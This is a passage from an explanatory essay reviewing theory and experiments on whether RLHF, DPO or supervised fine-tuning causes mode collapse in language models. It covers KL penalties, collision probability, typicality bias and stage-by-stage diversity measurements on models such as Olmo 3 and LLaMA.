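The KL penalty is also small when collapse affects the course of a story rather than each word. In *Lecture 10*, the code for the penalty sums the differences in log probability over all the tokens of an answer. In the earlier example of stories with ten equally likely kinds of ending, making every story end at a wedding adds only 2.3 nats of KL divergence for the entire story. At β = 0.2, a reward gain of 0.46 would offset the penalty. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit here, because above 2 nats its upper bound on T is greater than 1, the largest value T can take.

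### What fine-tuning does without the penalty

Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, but its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training examples. If the examples contain varied answers to the same question, a model that always gives the same one has a high loss.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how varied a model's answers are using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. For a distribution p, it is C(p) = Σ pᵢ². Four equally likely answers have a collision probability of 25%. Dividing the model's collision probability by that of the target population gives a ratio of 1 if the model is exactly as varied as the population. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices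 as the population.

Their main theorem limits the gap between the data distribution p and the model q:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Two independent draws have twice the KL divergence of one, so Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between the pairs to √KL. The chance that the two draws match therefore can't differ between p and q by more than √KL. Unlike the entropy bound, this bound doesn't depend on the number of options. It also applies to RLHF, with the trained model as p and its reference as q. A divergence of 0.1 nats can then raise the chance of a match by at most 32 percentage points, which supports Conmy and beren's second premise better than their own footnote does.

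Skobelev and colleagues also show why fine-tuning on too little data can narrow a model. Suppose the true split between two answers is 50–50, and two training runs on small samples produce 70–30 and 30–70. The average of the two splits is correct, but each model has a collision probability of 58% instead of 50%. Random errors therefore tend to make outputs more repetitive. Systematic errors can make them more or less repetitive, so a poorly fitted model can also be too varied.

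In their experiments, fine-tuning moved models' collision ratios both toward and away from the human level of 1. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning moved it further away, to 2.22 on one survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

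In a second test, the models wrote Python programs, which were compared by structure instead of by exact match. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models' programs varied less than those of human programmers, and the Qwen models' programs varied more. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level.

This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow outputs, but weaker evidence about models like text-davinci-002. The survey data contained many people's answers to each question, whereas instruction data often has one example answer per prompt, and a model trained on it for long enough can learn to assign nearly all its probability to that answer. FeedME also kept only samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7. If the top-rated answers to controversial questions were mostly tactful evasions, a model that fit the data perfectly would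 mostly give evasions too.

### Rewards on single answers

Conmy and beren knew of no strong argument that RLHF should narrow outputs more than fine-tuning does. Paul Christiano sketched one in his comments on janus's original post. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so its score doesn't account for how often the language model gives that answer, although people's preferences can depend on this. For example, a person who asks for a random number a hundred times does not want 97 every time, even though any single reply of 97 is fine.

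Without a penalty, the expected reward is the average of the rewards, weighted by how often the model gives each answer. No mixture of answers can average higher than its best answer, so if 97 scores even slightly above the other numbers, the best policy is to give it every time. Christiano thought a model could still learn a sensible randomized strategy in the limit, but that it might take orders of magnitude more labels.

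Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem. If a hundred labelers each write down a different number, the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over all hundred. FeedME is closer to RLHF because labelers rated each sample individually, but the ratings only decide which samples pass. Two numbers that both get a 7 go into the data as often as the earlier models produced them, and a slight preference between them has no further effect.

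Christiano also pointed out that some loss of randomness is intentional. If a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80%, the model should answer "Probably" every time rather than "Yes" in 80% of its replies and "No" in the rest. An evasive answer about bugs is a bad example of this, but low entropy on such a question isn't a fault in itself.

The problem comes from scoring answers separately, which reinforcement learning does not have to do. A comment under *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* gives the example of rewarding a model for solving a problem that its previous attempts failed to solve. An answer is then worth less the more it resembles the earlier ones, so the best policy keeps some entropy.

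The KL penalty weakens Christiano's argument but does not refute it. Suppose all 101 numbers start out equally likely and 97 has a reward 0.01 above the rest. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, 97 becomes about 5% more likely than any other number, a difference too small to notice. At β = 0.001, it becomes 22,000 times as likely, and the model names it 99.5% of the time.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) build on this exponential effect in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that under common settings the objective itself has a concentrated optimum, so a better training algorithm would only reach the collapsed distribution more accurately. Their project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), uses 0.001 as its example of a low β. They add that two answers with equal rewards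 keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, however small β is, so a correct but unusual answer remains less likely than a correct and common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy raises the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Two answers end up equally likely if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. With β at 0.2 and reference probabilities of 70% and 10%, the extra reward is 0.2 × ln 7, or about 0.39. They report that this improved diversity in language models and in models that design molecules, without reducing quality.

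The title of their paper is stronger than the formula justifies. With a large β, the optimum can stay close to a varied reference, as the four-answer example shows. When rewards are equal, RLHF preserves the reference's ratios, so it passes on an earlier bias. Only the exponential effect of unequal rewards is a reason to think RLHF narrows outputs more than supervised fine-tuning does.

Sinha, Elango and Liu argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that training on expected reward favors common answers over equally good rare ones, because the model samples the common ones more often and so reinforces them more. For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers 50% and 30% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8, and each correct answer scores 0.2 above it.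 Their equation multiplies this advantage by each answer's probability, so the first answer is reinforced by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, and the gap between them widens.

Sinha and colleagues say that collapse doesn't depend on the rewards being unequal. That is true of the two correct answers, but if every answer has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and training doesn't change the model. Their result also describes training without a KL penalty. They accept that a penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse, though they say it needs careful tuning. This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that, at the end point of training with the penalty, equally good answers have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

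### Raters' preference for familiar text

The reward model may favor typical answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of mode collapse to "typicality bias", raters' tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the finding, raters tend to prefer answers that are more likely under base models, even when the answers are equally correct. More data would not fix this, since a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias.

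Suppose raters' preference for typical text adds a term α ln π_ref(y) to the reward, where α measures the strength of that preference. In the optimum, the exponent on the reference probability then rises from 1 to 1 + α/β. If α equals β, every probability is squared before rescaling, so three equally good answers that start at 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. Sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, but RLHF builds the change into the model.

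Supervised fine-tuning can also pick up typicality bias. Labelers who prefer familiar text will give familiar samples a 7 out of 7 more often, and FeedME then trains on those samples. But RLHF divides the bias by β, so a weak penalty (small β) magnifies it, while fine-tuning doesn't amplify it beyond what is in the selected data. This is a second reason to expect RLHF to narrow outputs more.

### Whether text-davinci-002 inherited its habits

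If RLHF does narrow models, it might still have indirectly caused text-davinci-002's repetitive answers. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reasoned that if RLHF models wrote the samples in its training data and had the same attractors, then RLHF shaped the behavior and fine-tuning only "cloned" it. Another commenter agreed that this was likely. During RLHF, a model repeatedly trains on text it generates, so a habit that earns reward can reinforce itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy a fixed set of examples.

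Skobelev and colleagues' theorem makes such copying plausible, because a model that closely fits repetitive data must itself be repetitive. But the first commenter also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the earlier models. They could have been trained with RLHF, fine-tuned only on human-written text, or trained with FeedME themselves. In the last two cases, their outputs would not have contained any patterns from RLHF to copy.

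Text-davinci-003's varied numbers don't refute the hypothesis, because that model came too late to supply text-davinci-002's data. The KL argument doesn't rule out inheritance either, because an earlier RLHF model could have had a weak KL penalty or an already narrow reference model. The second commenter thought experiments on OpenAI's models could hardly settle the matter, because outsiders couldn't know what data the models were trained on. They proposed training new models on known data, each with a different method.

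## Experiments that measured each training stage separately

RLHF was hard to compare with supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's models because the training data was unknown and OpenAI never released the version of text-davinci-003 from after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. A fair test requires one base model, known training data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each training stage, so that each checkpoint differs from the previous one by only that stage.

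### Kirk and colleagues' summarization test

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) cited janus's post as speculation about how each training stage affects variety, and set out to measure this. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and used PPO to optimize the fine-tuned model against it. They set the KL penalty's β to 0.05, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

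They also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This uses a reward model but no reinforcement learning, so it helps show which of the two causes a change.

For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 and scored their variety in three ways:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different word sequences in the summaries, relative to the number expected for text of that length.
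- Semantic diversity is the average distance between the summaries' embeddings.
- Logical diversity is higher when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and lower when they imply each other, according to a classifier.

The RLHF model's summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's, but logical diversity was about the same. When Kirk and colleagues repeated the test on five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models, RLHF lowered all three scores. Semantic diversity fell by 69% to 87%, depending on the size. In the largest model, it fell from 0.45 to 0.06, and lexical diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

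This is strong evidence against the broad reading of Conmy and beren's title, because each RLHF model began as a copy of the fine-tuned model. But the diversity comparison leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. Fine-tuning may have removed little, since many Reddit users wrote the summaries.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts with one another. The gap in diversity between RLHF and fine-tuning was much smaller here. Best-of-N summaries were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's, so the reward model alone could not explain the gap. Kirk and colleagues called this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike even when the prompts differ. In the wedding-party story, janus had described a far stronger version of this effect.

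Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher penalties gave less varied summaries of a given post, and generally worse ones too. The formula for the optimum can't explain this, because a stronger penalty should keep the RLHF model closer to the more varied fine-tuned model, and with a large enough penalty the optimum is the fine-tuned model itself. PPO evidently did not reach that optimum in these runs, so the theory does not reliably predict what happens in a real training run.

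On a second task, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity in initial tests. They suspected this was because their measures suit short texts better than long answers, and noted that RLHF models also tend to write more. Another possible explanation, which nobody tested, is that the fine-tuned model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If those answers already lacked variety, the fine-tuned model's answers would have too, leaving RLHF less variety to remove.

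Other studies attributed the collapse to different stages. A 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony and colleagues distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites that paper as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward stage. It also cites studies that attributed narrowing to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks, or to direct preference optimization (DPO) in stories. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Karouzos and colleagues objected that none of these studies had separated the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

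### Three lineages of Olmo 3

To separate the training stages, Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a checkpoint from each stage. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, consisting of the base model and three lineages descended from it.

- The three Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million examples written by two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
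- The three Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, math problems, stories and questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' written reasoning and measured diversity only in their final answers. The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

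| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training, but Think lost most of its variety in fine-tuning and little in DPO, while Instruct lost a substantial amount in both. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the training data. Think learned from the answers of only two teacher models, which probably resembled each other. Skobelev and colleagues' theorem implies that a model that closely imitates such answers will be repetitive too. Think therefore had little variety left for DPO to remove, while Instruct had more.

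The −38 for Instruct is misleading because its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. Diversity rose from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning on broader data made a narrow model more varied. This supports the emphasis on data, but nobody knows how much diversity the base model would have lost if it had been fine-tuned directly on the Instruct data.

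Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level, since both lineages ended up with about a third of the base model's diversity. They suggest that developers would have to change the training algorithm to raise that level. Two lineages are not much evidence for this, especially since one was trained from the other's first checkpoint.

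The reinforcement learning results can't be carried over to RLHF, because in Olmo 3 this stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, and uses no KL penalty. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they hadn't improved much. On a set of school math problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. DPO is closer to RLHF because it learns from preferences, but a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for the Instruct lineage. All the models are also from one family and the same size, so other models may behave differently.

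The story prompts are a good test of Gwern's objection that token entropy can miss stories that are all alike. From the base model to the final Think model, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model's stories were more alike despite their more varied wording, so measuring wording alone would have wrongly suggested that the stories became more diverse. Some of the lexical increase may only reflect the base model repeating itself, as base models often do at low temperatures. An AI judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

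Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing. They made the Think models answer without it by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy on math problems fell by 18 to 32 percentage points, but variety did not recover, apart from small increases on stories and on one set of instructions. By contrast, janus had found that changing the format to a Python session made text-davinci-002's numbers more varied.

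### Lost errors and lost variety

Some of the loss in variety is harmless. If a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a math problem and training removes them, its answers become less diverse but more useful. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all answers and across only the correct ones.

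Suppose that training reduces diversity from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct answers. The drop is 0.20 among all answers and 0.12 among correct ones. By this measure, 60% of the total drop is real narrowing and the other 40% comes from removing errors.

The share of real narrowing varied widely:

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
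| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Math problems (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

A user can often get a better answer by sampling a model 16 times and voting, which means taking the most common result. Real narrowing makes voting less effective if the model keeps making the same mistake. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the final Think model without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model.

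Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different only if their results differed on at least one input, however different the code looked.

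By this standard, models trained on preferences or with reinforcement learning wrote more varied programs than models that had only been fine-tuned, and all the trained models wrote more varied programs than the base models. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more. For example, suppose that out of 32 attempts, a fine-tuned model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them different, while a preference-tuned model writes 28, 14 of them different. The second model gives the user more distinct programs, but half of its valid programs are duplicates.

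The advantage over fine-tuning was large for reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO. Shypula and colleagues classified a model that had gone through both stages as a reinforcement learning model, so their comparison doesn't isolate the last stage.

The same pattern appeared on 100 story prompts, but the scoring there makes the result harder to interpret. An AI judge rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the difference between the stories. Two mediocre stories, each rated 0.4, score 0.13 if their difference is 0.8. Two good stories, each rated 0.9, score 0.32 even if their difference is only 0.4. Higher quality can therefore hide a loss of variety. Without the quality ratings, the preference-tuned models' stories were more alike.

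Errors explain part of the drop in diversity on math and programming tasks. This does not justify the convergence in text-davinci-002's replies about bugs, or in a model whose stories all end at a wedding, since a story prompt has no single correct answer.

### The branching factor after each stage

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured token entropy as Conmy and beren had, but averaged it over whole answers instead of using a single token. The resulting measure, the branching factor, is e raised to the average entropy per token. It is the number of equally likely next tokens that would have the same entropy.

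Yang and colleagues used checkpoints from an open RLHF pipeline and had each model continue 11 story plots. The base model had a branching factor of 4.05, which fell to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning. Starting from the fine-tuned model, DPO reduced it to 2.17. They report the same figure for PPO, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, gives 2.19. Supervised fine-tuning thus removed about 0.54 nats per token, and either DPO or PPO removed only another 0.07 or 0.08.

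This supports Conmy and beren on their own measure, since fine-tuning accounts for most of the fall in entropy and PPO adds little. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why Kirk and colleagues found that PPO sharply reduced variety after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the branching factor cannot distinguish two wordings of one idea from two different ideas, so PPO could have made the stories much more alike without lowering the branching factor much. The fine-tuning data may also matter. If fine-tuning on Reddit summaries left Kirk and colleagues' model varied, PPO had more variety to remove, just as DPO had more to remove from Olmo 3's Instruct model than from its Think model.

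Even on this one measure, the stage with the larger effect varies between models. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% from fine-tuning and 25.6% from DPO. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that each stage's effect depends on the training recipe and the size of the model.

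They also tested iterative DPO, which repeats the training with new preferences about the model's latest answers. It preserved more variety than ordinary DPO. They suggest this is because fresh answers expose the model to possibilities that a fixed set of pairs leaves out. But PPO also trains on the model's fresh answers, and it reduced variety about as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh answers can't be the whole explanation.

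Yang and colleagues suspect that much of the narrowing comes from a few stock words, such as "Sure", that lead into predictable text the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, but let a smaller instruction-tuned model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. The branching factor dropped after a few of these supplied words, which were mostly near the start of the answer. The replies to "Are bugs real?" fit this idea because the first word largely determined which stock answer followed.

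### Whether a narrowed model can still be steered

Gwern had complained that text-davinci-003 was repetitive and hard to steer away from its habits. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested steering with multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question included two actions that reflected opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favor one side, then checked which side the models chose by default and whether they would switch when told to.

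Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they got worse at following instructions to take the other side. RLHF and DPO had both effects too, and a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer. The experiment doesn't rank the methods, and its training data were deliberately one-sided, but it shows that supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model harder to steer.

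When steering failed, the models usually could not identify which answer matched the requested value. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned them on this identification task alone. This restored much of their ability to switch sides, while their default choices stayed mostly the same.
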